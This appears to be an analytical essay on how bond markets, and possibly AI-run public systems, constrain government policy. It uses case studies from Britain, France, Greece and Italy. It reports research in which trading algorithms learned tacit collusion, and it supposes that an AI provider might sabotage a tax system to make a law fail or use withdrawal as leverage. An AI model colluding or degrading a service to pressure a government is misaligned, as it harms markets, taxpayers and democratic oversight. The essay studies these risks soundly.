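Monti's ministers also supported the Fiscal Compact, a 2012 treaty that committed most EU governments to near-balanced budgets. *Italy and the Fiscal Compact* attributes their support both to pressure on Italy, which no European rescue fund was strong enough to protect, and to the ministers' own pro-European views.

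### Counting forced reversals

Market pressure often both forces a government to adopt a policy and gives an excuse to ministers who already wanted it, because the pressure can change which faction wins. Suppose eight of twenty ministers want spending cuts, seven always oppose them, and five will accept them only if the currency is in danger. The cuts lose by twelve votes to eight in normal times, but win by thirteen to seven after a run on the currency. Investors have changed the result, but the eight ministers who already wanted cuts are likely to decide what to cut.

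Putnam draws a similar conclusion from the Bonn summit. Without foreign pressure, the governments would very probably not have changed their policies as they did, and without supporters at home, the pressure would not have been enough. Participants disagreed about how much each mattered. An official in Japan's finance ministry, which had opposed a stimulus, attributed its adoption 70% to foreign pressure and 30% to domestic politics. An official in the trade ministry, which had favoured it, guessed fifty-fifty.

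Whether markets forced a policy reversal depends on whose wishes count as the government's. Britain's 1976 reversal was forced if the cabinet's majority represents the government, but hardly if the Treasury does. Ministers' public explanations are an unreliable guide, because ministers may blame the markets when they want an excuse and deny market pressure when they want to look independent.

Leaders who invite pressure for policies they already want also make the effect of that pressure harder to measure. If ten governments sign IMF agreements and cut their deficits, but four had the votes to do so anyway, crediting the IMF with ten reversals overstates its effect. Researchers cannot easily identify those four, because they rarely observe what Vreeland and others call "political will". Excluding every case in which someone in government already favoured the policy would be just as misleading,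 since almost every finance ministry contains people who want to borrow less.

It is more accurate to estimate how much of a policy changed because of the pressure, and how much sooner.

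## Whether AI-driven trading would make market pressure faster and harsher

After the British mini-budget of 2022, falling gilt prices brought pension funds close to collapse within five days, while the government took ten days to make its first concession. AI could make such a sell-off much faster, but a prime minister would still have to persuade colleagues to change policy. Faster trading puts harsher pressure on a government mainly when investors have borrowed to buy bonds and need time to raise cash.

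### How government bonds trade now

An investor who wanted to sell a government bond used to phone a dealer, usually a bank, which bought the bond and held it until another buyer appeared. Many investors now ask several dealers for a price at once on an electronic platform. ICMA (2026), a trade association for the bond market, counted €70.7 trillion of trading in government bonds, including US Treasuries, in Europe in 2025. Half of that took place on organised trading venues.

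Since the 2008 financial crisis, regulation has made it more expensive for banks to buy bonds and hold them until they find a buyer, and hedge funds have taken over some of this work. Hedge funds account for more than half of electronic trading in European government bonds, according to the OECD's *In volatile markets, a diverse investor base is critical* (2026). On Tradeweb, a large platform, their share of gilt trading has reached around 63%, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds now account for majority of electronic UK gilt trading*.

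Hedge funds do much of this with borrowed money. In one common strategy, a fund buys a gilt for £95.00 and sells a futures contract, a promise to deliver the gilt later, for the equivalent of £95.10. The gain is only 10p, but if the fund puts in £2 of its own money and borrows the rest, that is a 5% return. If the gap between the two prices widens by £1, the fund loses half of its £2.

The funds borrow through repos, as LDI funds do. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators across countries, estimated that about $16 trillion of repos backed by government bonds was outstanding at the end of 2024, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB warns of financial stability challenges in repo markets* (2026). It put hedge funds' borrowing at $3 trillion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Leveraged Bond Trades Need More Scrutiny for Risk, FSB Warns* (2026). Finadium's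 *BoE stability report highlights gilt repo, flags future leverage ratio changes* reports that in Britain, a small number of hedge funds account for more than 90% of the net borrowing against gilts.

Much of this trading is automated, but AI's part in it was still modest in early 2026. FMSB's *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by an industry standards body, found that firms mostly used AI inside larger systems, for instance to forecast prices or choose where to send an order. FMSB knew of no firm using generative AI to trade directly. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026), trading firms used the more autonomous kinds of AI mainly for research, coding and surveillance.

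Evidence of this kind goes out of date quickly. In *Agents of change*, a speech she gave as a deputy governor of the Bank, Breeden (2026) warned that trading practice could change fast. She noted that the length of the software tasks the best models could complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and every four months in 2024.

### Reading the news

AI most clearly affects how quickly investors understand an announcement. When the OBR accidentally released its November 2025 forecast early, the ten-year gilt yield fell and then rose as investors read further. Software that reads the whole document in seconds could prevent most of that swing and help prices settle sooner.

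By making analysis cheaper, AI could also lead investors to watch more than the few things they track now. Studying a rich country's budget in detail rarely earns enough to cover an analyst's salary, but it could easily cover the cost of running a language model. Investors might then react to a pension rule whose cost appears only after twenty years. They would still care mainly about inflation and whether the government will repay its debt.

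### Placing orders

Computers already place orders in fractions of a second, so AI can add little speed. It matters more whether automated traders keep offering to buy and sell when prices jump.

On the morning of 15 October 2014, the yield on ten-year US Treasuries fell by about 16 basis points and rose back within 12 minutes. Its range for the day was 37 basis points. Larger swings had occurred only three times since 1998, each after an important policy announcement, according to Treasury & Risk's *Banks called out for Treasuries volatility* (2015). Five US agencies examined the trading records and found no single cause. JD Supra reported that some firms had switched off their automated quotes to limit their risk, which made trading harder. Yet volumes stayed high, and the agencies could not explain why.

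The episode put no pressure on the American government. Yields fell, and even a jump would have raised the government's borrowing costs only if it had been selling bonds in the minutes before the move reversed.

Algorithms that learn by trial and error may even make prices respond less to news. The economists Dou, Goldstein and Ji studied speculators that have private information and trade by reinforcement learning, in which software repeats whatever has earned a profit. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), which summarises their work, the algorithms learned without communicating to trade less aggressively on their information, and they earned more than traders should earn when they compete.

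Suppose two funds know that a gilt is worth £2 less than its price, and that every £100 million they sell lowers the price by 50p. If they compete, each sells about £133 million at the resulting price and makes £0.89 million. If each sells only £100 million, the price falls by £1 instead of £1.33, and each makes £1 million. But either fund could make £1.13 million by selling £150 million while the other still sold £100 million, so the restraint is hard to sustain.

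Dou and colleagues found two ways in which algorithms sustain collusion. An algorithm may learn that aggressive trading brings retaliation, though this happens only when prices are not too efficient and the information gap is not too large. Or several algorithms may share a bias in how they learn, such as abandoning aggressive trades after a few unlucky losses, which can happen even in efficient markets.

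Such algorithms would soften the first reaction to a bad budget. But they also make the market less liquid, so a fund forced to sell would push prices down further. The result applies best to private information. A budget speech is public, so other traders could profit by reacting faster.

### Similar models selling together

In classic laboratory experiments on herding, people sometimes ignore their own information about an asset and copy other traders. Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated these experiments with language models in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. The models relied more on their own information than people do, which suggests that AI advice could lead to fewer bubbles. But Hansen and Lee could also induce the models to herd when herding was the best choice. They think this kind of herding improves market discipline, though it could still affect financial stability.

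Trading models can also sell at the same time without copying one another. Suppose 101 traders each have a 60% chance of judging a budget correctly. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong only about 2% of the time, but if they all rely on the same model, they will all be wrong 40% of the time. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* makes the same point about learning agents that share training data.

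Simulated markets give mixed evidence on how AI traders behave. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), prices mostly stayed near the asset's underlying value, and bubbles were weaker than in markets of people. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found more human-like behaviour in a market of only AI traders, and suggests that models learn it from human writing. *Machine Spirits* (2026) argues that researchers need to study mixtures of models, because real markets will combine different providers' models with human traders. The Bank of England is working with the Bank for International Settlements on a simulation in which language models manage portfolios.

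After war began in the Middle East in late February 2026, hedge funds with similar positions sold about twice as many gilts as pension funds and insurers had sold in 2022 before the Bank of England intervened. The hedge funds' sales also carried more interest-rate risk, though the difference was smaller because the pension funds had sold longer-dated gilts. But the pension funds' sales overwhelmed the market in a week, while the hedge funds sold over a month and other investors absorbed the gilts.

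The comparison suggests that the pace of selling can matter as much as the amount, although speed was not the only difference between the two episodes. LDI funds held more cash by 2026, and collateral calls on interest-rate derivatives came to about £0.4 billion in the first days of the conflict, compared with £13 billion in 2022. If similar AI models had led hedge funds to sell everything in a few days, the damage would probably have been greater.

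### Collateral and short loans

If AI-driven trading makes prices fall in an hour instead of a week, borrowers will face demands for collateral all at once, even though their contracts require the same amount. AI could also help borrowers prepare by forecasting these demands and arranging the cash to meet them. That would have helped UK pension trustees, who were slow to act in 2022.

Lenders withdrawing funding may be a greater danger than collateral calls. Much of hedge funds' gilt funding lasts a week or less, so a bank can cut it by declining to renew a loan. In an earlier Bank of England exercise, many hedge funds and LDI funds said they would have to close positions if dealers offered less repo funding. If several banks' risk models led them to cut that funding on the same evening, those funds would have to sell the next morning.

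*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) models such a run as a game in which staying invested is profitable only if enough other investors stay. AI helps investors predict each other's moves sooner, so a run that once took days or weeks might take minutes or hours. The same ability can prevent a run if the investors' software predicts that others will stay or that the central bank will step in. The model explains why AI could shorten a crisis, but the estimate of minutes or hours is a judgement rather than a measurement.

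### The case for calmer markets

The Dutch financial regulator, the AFM, expects well-governed AI to improve how markets form prices (*AI in Capital Markets*, 2026). That would help most when investors fear something that a careful reading would rule out. Kwarteng's mini-budget came without an official forecast, and AI could have produced many rough estimates of its cost within minutes.

Accurate forecasts would not prevent every panic. In Calvo's model, fear of default can cause default, so even investors with perfect foresight could end up with either default or repayment, depending on what they believe about one another. AI systems that share training data might settle on the same belief faster, whether they expect default or repayment.

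AI could also help ministers distinguish forced selling from investors' reaction to policy. Every evening, software could repeat the comparison of gilts that Pinter and colleagues made for 2022 and estimate how much of a fall in prices was a reaction to the budget. But the Bank of England says it still has limited information on who ultimately owns gilts, and only partial data on funds based abroad. Better information would not guarantee buyers either, because a hedge fund that recognises forced selling may wait for a lower price, as some seem to have done in 2022.

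Central banks would have to act faster too. In 2022 the Bank of England responded overnight to fund managers' warnings, but a run that took an hour would be over before such a response arrived. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore suggest that authorities use their own AI and set up facilities that respond automatically. But investors who can count on such support may borrow more. An automatic facility might also protect a government from investors' objections to its policies, unless it could distinguish sales made in objection from forced sales.

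Breeden raises the possibility of a market-wide circuit breaker or kill switch to halt trading when faulty models cause a meltdown. This would be hard to apply to government bonds, since about half of European trading by value takes place outside organised venues. During a halt, funds also could not sell bonds to meet collateral calls, so they would need lenders to agree to wait. According to FMSB, firms already use controls outside the AI itself to limit prices, order sizes and positions. These controls restrain one faulty model, but they do little when hundreds of firms each sell a permitted amount.

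### Faster prices and the government's costs

Faster price moves barely change a government's interest bill. Britain plans to sell about £250 billion of gilts in 2026-27, or roughly £5 billion a week. Suppose yields rise by one percentage point and stay there. If they rise evenly over a fortnight, the government pays an average of half a point extra on the £10 billion it sells in that time. If they jump in a minute, it pays the full point, which is £50 million a year more in interest than with the gradual rise. Selling a whole year's gilts at the higher yield adds about £2.5 billion a year.

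A jump that reverses within an hour would barely affect the five-day average the OBR uses for its interest rates. But voters might feel a lasting rise sooner. Some British lenders withdrew mortgage offers within days of the mini-budget, and automated pricing could reduce that to hours.

Speed makes the pressure much harsher when a sell-off threatens pension funds or banks, because ministers then face a financial emergency as well as higher borrowing costs. But the emergency might not last long enough to force a policy reversal. If the central bank ended it within a day, ministers could wait to see where yields settled.

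### When markets move faster than a cabinet

In 1976 the British cabinet spent more than a week arguing over the IMF's terms, and ministers presented rival plans. If a crisis lasted only a few hours, the first decisions would fall to the central bank, the finance minister and the head of government. They would have little time to work out what alternatives would cost, so they would probably rely on whatever plan officials had ready, which would give more influence to the people who prepared it.

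Governments also differ in how fast they can retreat. Trump could suspend tariffs alone within hours. A prime minister who has announced a tax cut can promise to withdraw it just as quickly, but may need parliament to change the law. Investors then have to assess, directly or through software, whether the promise will hold. In 2011, Italy's government softened its budget within weeks, once yields had fallen, so a trading system trained on past episodes might give such promises less weight. The government would then have to do something harder to undo, such as replace the finance minister.

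Ministers could gain time by announcing budgets after trading closes on a Friday, though investors could still react on Monday. They could also test a draft budget on the kinds of language model that investors use, and remove any measures the models rated poorly. In that case investors could influence the budget without selling any bonds, and nobody outside the finance ministry would know.

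## What made the constraint visible

Investors' influence on a budget has often been hard to see, even without AI. When the French government was under severe pressure in February 1983, only a small circle in Paris knew how close the country was to needing an outside loan. The British government also faced severe pressure in September 2022, but anyone with a trading screen could watch gilt yields rise within hours of the mini-budget.

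### Six conditions

The five conditions for market discipline concern whether investors changed a policy. Whether an outsider could tell depends on six others:

1. There is a public price or quantity that changes often, such as a bond yield.
2. The government announced its policy on a known date.
3. The gap between the announcement and the market's reaction is short.
4. Many independent actors are able to withdraw their money.
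5. There is a comparison country or bond that the policy should affect less.
6. There is a recorded reversal.

A sudden price move is easier to attribute to news than a gradual one, because prices also move at random. Suppose a yield rises or falls at random by about 5 basis points on an ordinary day. These moves partly cancel out, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of days, typically reaching about 50 basis points over 100 trading days. A rise of 50 basis points on budget day is therefore ten times the usual daily move and almost certainly a reaction to news, while the same rise spread over five months is about what chance alone would produce.

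Comparing yields across countries helps to separate the effects of one government's policy from causes that several countries share. By the evening of 17 October 2022, most of the rise in British yields since the mini-budget was part of a worldwide rise, but an observer who looked only at British yields would have blamed the government for it.

The number of actors helps show whether the constraint is structural. A single bank that stops lending may be carrying out a threat. When thousands of bondholders sell on the same day, they are more likely to be acting on a shared expectation than on a plan, though similar contracts or computer models can also make them sell together.

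| | France 1983 | Greece 2015 | Britain 2022 | Britain 1976 | Italy 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Main signal** | Foreign reserves | Cap on emergency lending | Gilt yields | Foreign reserves | Spread over Germany |
| **Public and frequent** | Partly: daily exchange rate, late reserve figures | Partly: cap reviewed often, deposit figures monthly | Yes | Partly: daily exchange rate, but borrowing hid the loss of reserves | Yes |
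| **Dated announcement** | Partly: a programme spread over months | Yes: referendum called on 26 June | Yes: 23 September | Weak: the Treasury itself wanted a lower pound | Yes: 27 September |
| **Short gap** | Mixed: money left at once, but the last austerity plan came 22 months later | Yes: two days to the freeze | Yes: hours | No: months | Mostly: days to weeks |
| **Many actors** | Yes | Depositors yes, but one council set the cap | Partly: a few firms made most of the forced sales | Yes, until the IMF set terms | Yes, alongside the European Commission |
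| **Comparison** | Partly: West Germany, whose own news moved the mark | Weak | Yes: foreign bonds and other gilts | Weak | Yes: German bonds |
| **Recorded reversal** | Yes, though austerity began earlier | Yes: 13 July | Yes: 3 to 17 October | Yes: December | Partly: a smaller deficit, main policies kept |

Britain in 2022 comes closest to meeting all six conditions, followed by Italy in 2018, although Italy's government changed rather little. The constraints on France in 1983 and Britain in 1976 were harder to observe, but both governments gave up more. The constraints that are easiest to observe are therefore not always the strongest.

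### Reserves, the lending cap and gilt yields

When a central bank defends an exchange rate, outsiders can look up the rate but depend on the bank for figures on its reserves. The bank has good reason not to disclose a shortage, because the news would encourage more selling of the currency.

After the French devaluation of June 1982, The Spectator (1982) could only estimate that France had used up nearly half its reserves. A French Senate report from later that year put the remaining reserves at 260 billion francs at the end of August, including 170 billion in gold. The other 90 billion would have paid for about six weeks of imports. The main changes in reserves that the report listed between May 1981 and May 1982 add up to a net loss of 64 billion francs. The magazine's estimate is therefore plausible if it excluded gold, but much too high if it included it.

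Even the published reserve figures could mislead. Half-yearly revaluations of the gold changed the total although the quantity stayed the same. The Bank of France had also borrowed 22 billion francs abroad, through a commercial bank, to help defend the currency. As in Britain in 1976, such borrowing could make the reserves look healthier than they were.

By March 1983 newspaper readers knew that the franc was in trouble. NZPA-Reuter's *France in currency row* described several weeks of turbulence and a French threat to leave the European Monetary System (EMS). Readers did not know that on 21 February Élisabeth Guigou, one of Mitterrand's advisers, had warned him that France had borrowed 90 billion francs in 1982 and could borrow no more abroad without conditions. If the franc left the EMS, she wrote, France would have to ask the European Community or the IMF for money before the end of the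 year.

Hubert Védrine, then Mitterrand's diplomatic adviser, quoted this warning 13 years later in his memoir, *Les mondes de François Mitterrand* (1996). According to Védrine, the president told the public he had made his decision because he did not want to isolate France in Europe and wanted to fight unemployment, inflation and the external deficit.

The European Central Bank announced its decisive step in Greece the day it took it, but in terms few people could interpret. In the summary at the top of its statement of 28 June 2015, the ECB said that emergency lending would stay at Friday's level. DW's *ECB maintains funding for Greek banks* (2015) described this as a decision not to cut a lifeline, and added that the amount would not rise. Only readers who knew how near the banks were to the lending limit could tell that leaving it unchanged would force them to close.

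Gilt yields in 2022 needed much less explanation. They changed throughout the day, anyone could compare them with foreign yields, and households soon noticed the effect on mortgage offers.

### A signal that ministers have to interpret

Ministers can also find market pressure hard to interpret. Hacker and Pierson (2002), in *Business Power and Social Policy*, call the structural power of business a "signaling device", which leaves officials to work out what would bring investment back. The signal is stronger when officials believe that firms will leave, which depends partly on how easily the firms can move. Policies that do not threaten profits do not trigger the signal. It may also be mixed, because a policy that hurts some firms can help others.

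Truss's government had to find out by trial what would calm investors. Its first two tax concessions did not calm them, but the third did. Ministers could judge roughly from yields whether they had done enough, but not which tax cut to abandon. Even this may overstate what yields showed, because forced selling was also moving them during those weeks. Greek ministers did not have to guess, because their creditors had written down what they wanted.

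Businesses also warn policymakers in words. They regularly argue that tax rises will hurt investment, but policymakers do not always believe them, according to *Structural Power in Latin America* (2016), an article on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. Lobbying can also make officials fear that a reform will reduce investment when they had expected it to do no harm. In *Structural Power and Public Policy*, Bernhagen and Bräuninger (2005) modelled when elected politicians change their pledges in response to business lobbying and when they override it.

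A company can easily warn that it will leave, even if it would stay anyway. Someone who sells a bond because of a belief will lose money if that belief is wrong. A fall in bond prices is therefore usually better evidence of what investors expect than a bank economist's warning, but it shows less clearly what would fix the problem.

### Prices that move for other reasons

This advantage disappears when investors are forced to sell. Pinter and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall in gilt prices in 2022 to forced selling by liability-driven investment (LDI) funds. If they are right, a minister who took the whole fall as a measure of investors' objections to the tax cuts would have overestimated those objections by a factor of about two.

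The fall also depended on who was willing to buy. The Bank of England's *Financial stability buy/sell tools* describes how other firms quickly became less willing to handle the funds' sales. Official sales of gilts were also due to rise from about £10 billion a month to about £25 billion, partly because the Bank planned to sell some of its holdings.

The French franc also moved for several reasons at once. On 6 March 1983 the French left did badly in the first round of local elections, and Helmut Kohl won the general election in West Germany. The mark soared and the franc slumped. Investors may have drawn conclusions about future French policy, but they also had the German result to react to.

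Mitterrand's advisers also watched the monthly trade deficit, which had reached 12.2 billion francs in September 1982, because they thought investors would sell francs if it grew too large. Eloire notes that the wider deficit was largely a temporary effect of the two earlier devaluations. A devaluation raises import prices at once, while exporters need time to win new customers, so the published deficit could widen at first even though the policy was meant to narrow it.

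### Constraints that leave no event

A constraint can also bind without a sell-off, because governments avoid provoking one. Suppose a cabinet wants to borrow an extra £40 billion but thinks investors would punish anything above £20 billion. It debates only whether to borrow £10 billion or £20 billion, and chooses £20 billion. A reporter following the debate sees the big spenders win, although fear of investors has already halved what they wanted. Hacker and Pierson make the same point about studies that look only at conflicts between options that reached a vote.

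Their main example is the United States before the Great Depression, when individual states made most social policy. A state that taxed or regulated its employers risked losing them to its neighbours. By 1929 only six states had passed old-age pension laws. These offered small benefits to the destitute, and counties could choose not to take part. About 1,000 people nationwide received such a pension, at a total cost of around $200,000.

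Laws that employers wanted did much better. In 1910 the National Association of Manufacturers surveyed 25,000 employers about automatic compensation for workplace accidents, and 95% were in favour. States adopted such laws rapidly from that year.

Hacker and Pierson conclude that fear of driving business away was the main reason the states did so little. Courts hostile to regulating employment might have produced a similar pattern by striking down the laws that employers disliked most. But government commissions consistently cited economic harm as their reason for postponing reform, which supports Hacker and Pierson's explanation.

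When the Depression shifted policymaking to Washington, firms could no longer escape a law by moving to another state, and Congress passed the Social Security Act in 1935. The Depression also changed much else, so the timing only suggests that the weaker constraint helped the Act pass. But if Hacker and Pierson are right, the constraint became easier to see once it had weakened.

### Why famous reversals mislead

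Suppose, using invented numbers, that fear of investors changes 100 policies over several decades. Ministers drop 70 of them before proposing them and soften another 20 before announcing them. They announce the remaining 10 in full, then dramatically reverse 4 of those. Someone who studies only those 4 will find the pressure easy to see every time, although at least 90 of the 100 changes happened out of public view. France in 1983, Greece in 2015 and Britain in 2022 are well known partly because their governments reversed course in public.

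Choosing cases because governments reversed course also leaves out large market moves after which governments kept their policies. In 2026, Japanese yields reached their highest level in three decades and the French spread reached its widest since 2011, but neither government had withdrawn its main policy by early December. Looking only at famous reversals therefore makes market moves seem to predict policy changes better than they do.

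A dramatic moment can also hide the slower change around it. In *1983 : le « tournant » en question*, Galeazzi and Duchaussoy (2011) agree with Fulla that the French reversal began well before March 1983. They think the Socialist Party's failure to notice the early signs probably made that month look like a sharper break than it was.

### Pressure, source and effect

An outsider may see the pressure on a government without knowing who is applying it or whether it changes policy. In Britain in 2022, the pressure was public within hours, but it was not publicly known where it came from. Pinter and colleagues needed records of individual trades held by the Bank of England to estimate how much of the pressure was due to forced selling, and they published their result in July 2024, 22 months after the mini-budget.

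In Greece, the source of the lending cap was public from the start because the ECB announced its own decisions. The intentions of its Governing Council members are still disputed.

Young, Banerjee and Schwartz (2018) argue in *Capital Strikes as a Corporate Political Strategy* that researchers have overemphasised donations and lobbying relative to the power of large banks and companies over the flow of capital. They treat some disinvestment as deliberate. But the flow of money alone may not show whether a withdrawal was planned or came from thousands of separate decisions to sell.

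The effect on policy is usually the hardest of the three to establish. Duck of Minerva's *The Structural Power of Business as a Causal Hypothesis* warns against assuming that a firm or industry has power over policymakers just because it has large resources or is important to the economy.

In France, much of the effect took place inside the government before the public could see it. Of the 34 participants Eloire identified, 6 favoured austerity in 1981, 17 in 1982 and 21 in 1983. Pressure on the franc may have changed some of their minds, but the count alone cannot show that.

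Witnesses still disagree about when Mitterrand decided, according to Galeazzi and Duchaussoy. Some say that he hesitated until the end, others that he had always meant to stay in the EMS. Védrine says that Mitterrand weighed the two options for four days and then pretended to be undecided to get better terms from West Germany. When Delors told reporters in Brussels that he could not rule out leaving the EMS, they could not tell whether this was real doubt or a bargaining tactic.

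## Whether performance signals from AI-run systems could discipline governments

If AI systems ran much of production or public administration, governments would depend on those systems and on the companies that supply them, much as they now depend on bond investors. A performance signal is a regularly reported measure of how well a system works, such as output, error rate, cost or downtime. If output fell after a new law, or a supplier withdrew its service, ministers might have to change the law, as some have changed budgets after bond yields rose. This is conjecture, because no government yet relies on AI that much.

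### From dependence on citizens to dependence on AI

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, staff the administration and serve in the army. Tax collection works mostly because people comply voluntarily. If AI did most of the work and generated most of the revenue, governments would have less reason to look after people. The paper gives the example of rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and can be less responsive to their citizens.

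They expect governments to adopt AI anyway, because it would cut costs, help them keep up with other states and give them more control. Unlike officials, AI systems under effective control don't refuse orders or build up power of their own. Replacing officials with AI could therefore free a government from that constraint but make it dependent on a supplier.

Oil states show that dependence on a resource can force a change of policy. After the oil price collapsed in 2020, Saudi Arabia raised its value-added tax from 5% to 15%. But the oil price is public, and many buyers and sellers help set it. A government could also repair or replace a failing AI system, while Saudi Arabia could not quickly replace its oil income.

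*Position* (2026), which proposes a "token tax" on AI, also compares AI revenue with oil. It recommends passing the tax before governments lose the incentive to do so. The comparison is too pessimistic in places, since the paper says most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is untrue. Norway earns a lot from oil and has remained democratic, so the institutions a country has before the money arrives matter.

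A 2025 reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that ordinary citizens could lose influence but doubts that everyone would. If AI systems do what the people controlling them want, the leaders of states and AI companies should keep their power. A fall in output would then put pressure on those leaders only if they needed the output or feared the people who needed it. The reply also argues that people could deal with gradual problems as they emerge, though they would have to notice the problems first.

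Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include feedback that worsens the danger but omit both organised opposition and feedback that slows the danger. A public failure of an AI system could provoke that opposition. But Jedlička also stresses that people respond to their interpretation of events. Voters who blamed a failure on AI might demand that the government stop using it rather than change the new law.

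### Signals and sanctions

A rise in bond yields informs a government and also acts as a sanction, because it makes the government's next loan more expensive whether or not ministers pay attention. Most performance measures provide only information. If a ministry learns that its benefits system now makes mistakes in 4% of cases instead of 2%, it can decide to do nothing, and most of the harm falls on claimants.

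| Event | What ministers learn | Cost to the government if they do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A benefits system makes more mistakes | Something is wrong with the rules, the data or the software | Small, unless voters or courts object |
| A tax system collects less | Something has reduced revenue | Lost revenue, which it must borrow or save elsewhere |
| A provider raises its price | The provider expects the government to pay | A larger bill, unless it can switch |
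| A provider withdraws | Little, unless the provider explains why | Loss of the service until it finds a replacement |

Voters can punish a government for poor performance figures if they see the figures and care about them. Ministers may also act on the figures because they want the service to work, but then the system has provided information without constraining them.

A provider that withdraws because it dislikes a law is making a demand, even if it does not state one. The government could therefore bargain with the provider, which it cannot do with thousands of bondholders.

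### A tax agency that collects less

Suppose a tax agency uses an AI system to assess returns and pursue unpaid tax. A new law changes how companies pay tax on their profits. Forecasters expect the agency to collect £100 billion in the next quarter, but it collects £97 billion. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

An outsider who sees only the total can infer very little, because several different causes could each produce the same £3 billion shortfall. Companies may have moved profits abroad to avoid the tax, or the economy may have weakened. The software may be applying the new rules wrongly, or the provider may have cut the computing power it devotes to the agency's work.

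Separate figures for each tax would narrow down the possible causes of the shortfall. Suppose company taxes brought in £37.6 billion instead of £40 billion, a shortfall of 6%, and all other taxes brought in £59.4 billion instead of £60 billion, a shortfall of 1%. If a weaker economy reduced revenue from every tax by 1%, that would explain £1 billion of the £3 billion total shortfall. The other £2 billion is specific to company taxes, which the law changed.

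That £2 billion could still come from companies avoiding tax or from mistakes in the software. To find out, the agency could ask human auditors to recheck a random sample of company returns. Suppose they find that the system now misses 4% of the tax companies owe, up from 1% before the law. The extra mistakes cost about £1.2 billion, so the companies' response to the law accounts for the other £0.8 billion or so. An outsider who blamed the law for the whole £3 billion would have overestimated that response almost fourfold. The auditors would need a large sample, because a few big companies pay much of the tax.

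Establishing whether the provider was at fault would be harder. The agency could give the new rules to an earlier version of the software and run both versions on the same returns. If the earlier version found more tax, a later update probably caused the difference. But this would not show whether the provider had made an honest mistake or wanted the law to fail. The timing of the European Central Bank's decisions on Greece in 2015 leaves the same doubt about motive.

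The response may also be one that nobody chose. Suppose the software passes unfamiliar cases to human staff, who can handle 10% of all returns. If the new law makes 20% of returns unfamiliar, half of those cases wait in a queue and the agency collects less. Engineers may have written that rule years before the law existed. By contrast, if thousands of companies each decided to move profits abroad, the pressure would resemble a bond sell-off, but it would have little to do with AI.

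A backlog like this would follow almost any unfamiliar law, good or bad, and it would shrink as engineers adapted the software. A government that treated it as evidence against the law would tend to keep old laws for no good reason. Ministers could also repair the system and keep the law, a choice they do not have with bondholders. The backlog would push them to change the law only if repairs were slower or more expensive than changing it.

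### What outsiders could see

Some of the six conditions that made market pressure visible would apply to an AI-run tax agency better than others. Many governments already publish their tax receipts every month, so the public would have a figure that changes fairly often. But the AI system may produce its own measurements. If the same software both assesses tax and estimates how much goes unpaid, one fault could reduce collection and hide the loss. Money arriving in the treasury's account provides an independent check, as electricity delivered or patients treated would for other AI-run systems. No such simple count shows whether the system treated each taxpayer correctly, so someone outside the agency would have to audit its decisions.

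Governments announce new laws on known dates, but providers may update their software without telling the public. If a provider changed its model in the week a law took effect, outsiders would probably blame the law for any drop in performance. A public log of updates would make that mistake less likely.

A law could take a long time to affect revenue, because companies often pay tax months after they earn the profits. Other news would arrive in the meantime. The agency's engineers might notice more rejected cases within hours, but the public would not see this unless the agency published daily figures.

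The analogy's greatest weakness is probably that few independent actors would set the signal. One provider might serve many agencies, so a single decision by its managers could affect all of them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes a scenario with about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt and sell AI products. That would give governments more choice, but if many of the smaller firms relied on the same few models, their services could still fail together.

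Comparisons could identify causes more clearly for AI-run systems than for bonds. If two regions used the same software and only one changed its law, a difference in tax collection would point to the law. A difference between regions with the same law but different software providers would point to the provider. Neither comparison is possible when a whole country adopts one law and one system at the same time.

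A policy reversal might leave no public record. Parliament would have to repeal a law openly, but an agency could quietly instruct the software to stop enforcing part of it. If the contract was confidential, outsiders might never learn about the instruction, or about a threat from the provider that led to it.

### Measuring dependence before a failure

Watching a system work well every day reveals little about what would happen without it. The staff who once did the work may have left, and a new provider would need time to obtain the data and learn the rules. In the example, the agency collects about £7.7 billion a week. If the software stopped and the remaining staff could collect only a fifth of that, the government would be about £6 billion short each week, more than the roughly £5 billion of gilts that Britain sells in an average week. Most of the tax would probably arrive eventually,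 but the government would have to borrow in the meantime, and bond investors could then put pressure on it as well.

Planned outages could reveal this dependence more cheaply. Suppose the agency has 40 offices of equal size and switches off the software in 4 of them, chosen at random, for one week. If those offices collected half as much as usual, the test would delay about £0.4 billion of revenue. A one-week test would understate the harm of a longer failure, because backlogs would grow. But repeated tests would also keep staff in practice, which would reduce the agency's dependence on the software.

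The agency could also give a tenth of its cases to a rival provider. It would pay more, but it would always have a comparison and a working replacement. Outside auditors could check the results if the contract gave them access to the software's records.

Taxpayers could use their own AI assistants to check their assessments, which would provide many independent observations. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, a 2025 essay, argues that personal AI representatives help only marginally, because states and corporations are powerful agents too. The tax agency would still hold information about other taxpayers that no individual could see.

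Governments would have a reason to keep the results of planned outages secret, as central banks do when their reserves are low. A provider that learned how badly an agency coped without its software could charge more at the next renewal. Trained staff and a second provider also help a government measure its dependence, but they weaken the constraint by making it easier for the government to ignore a provider's withdrawal.

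### The June 2026 withdrawal

A limited test came in June 2026, when customers of the American AI company Anthropic suddenly lost access to two of its models. Anthropic had released one of them, Fable 5, to the public only three days earlier, according to SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation. The other, Mythos 5, was available only to selected partners, many of which used it to find weaknesses in software.

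On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. To comply, the company disabled both models for every customer but left its other models running (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026)). The episode gives some idea of what happens to users and agencies when a service disappears, but it cannot show whether a provider could force a government to change policy, because here the state cut off the provider.

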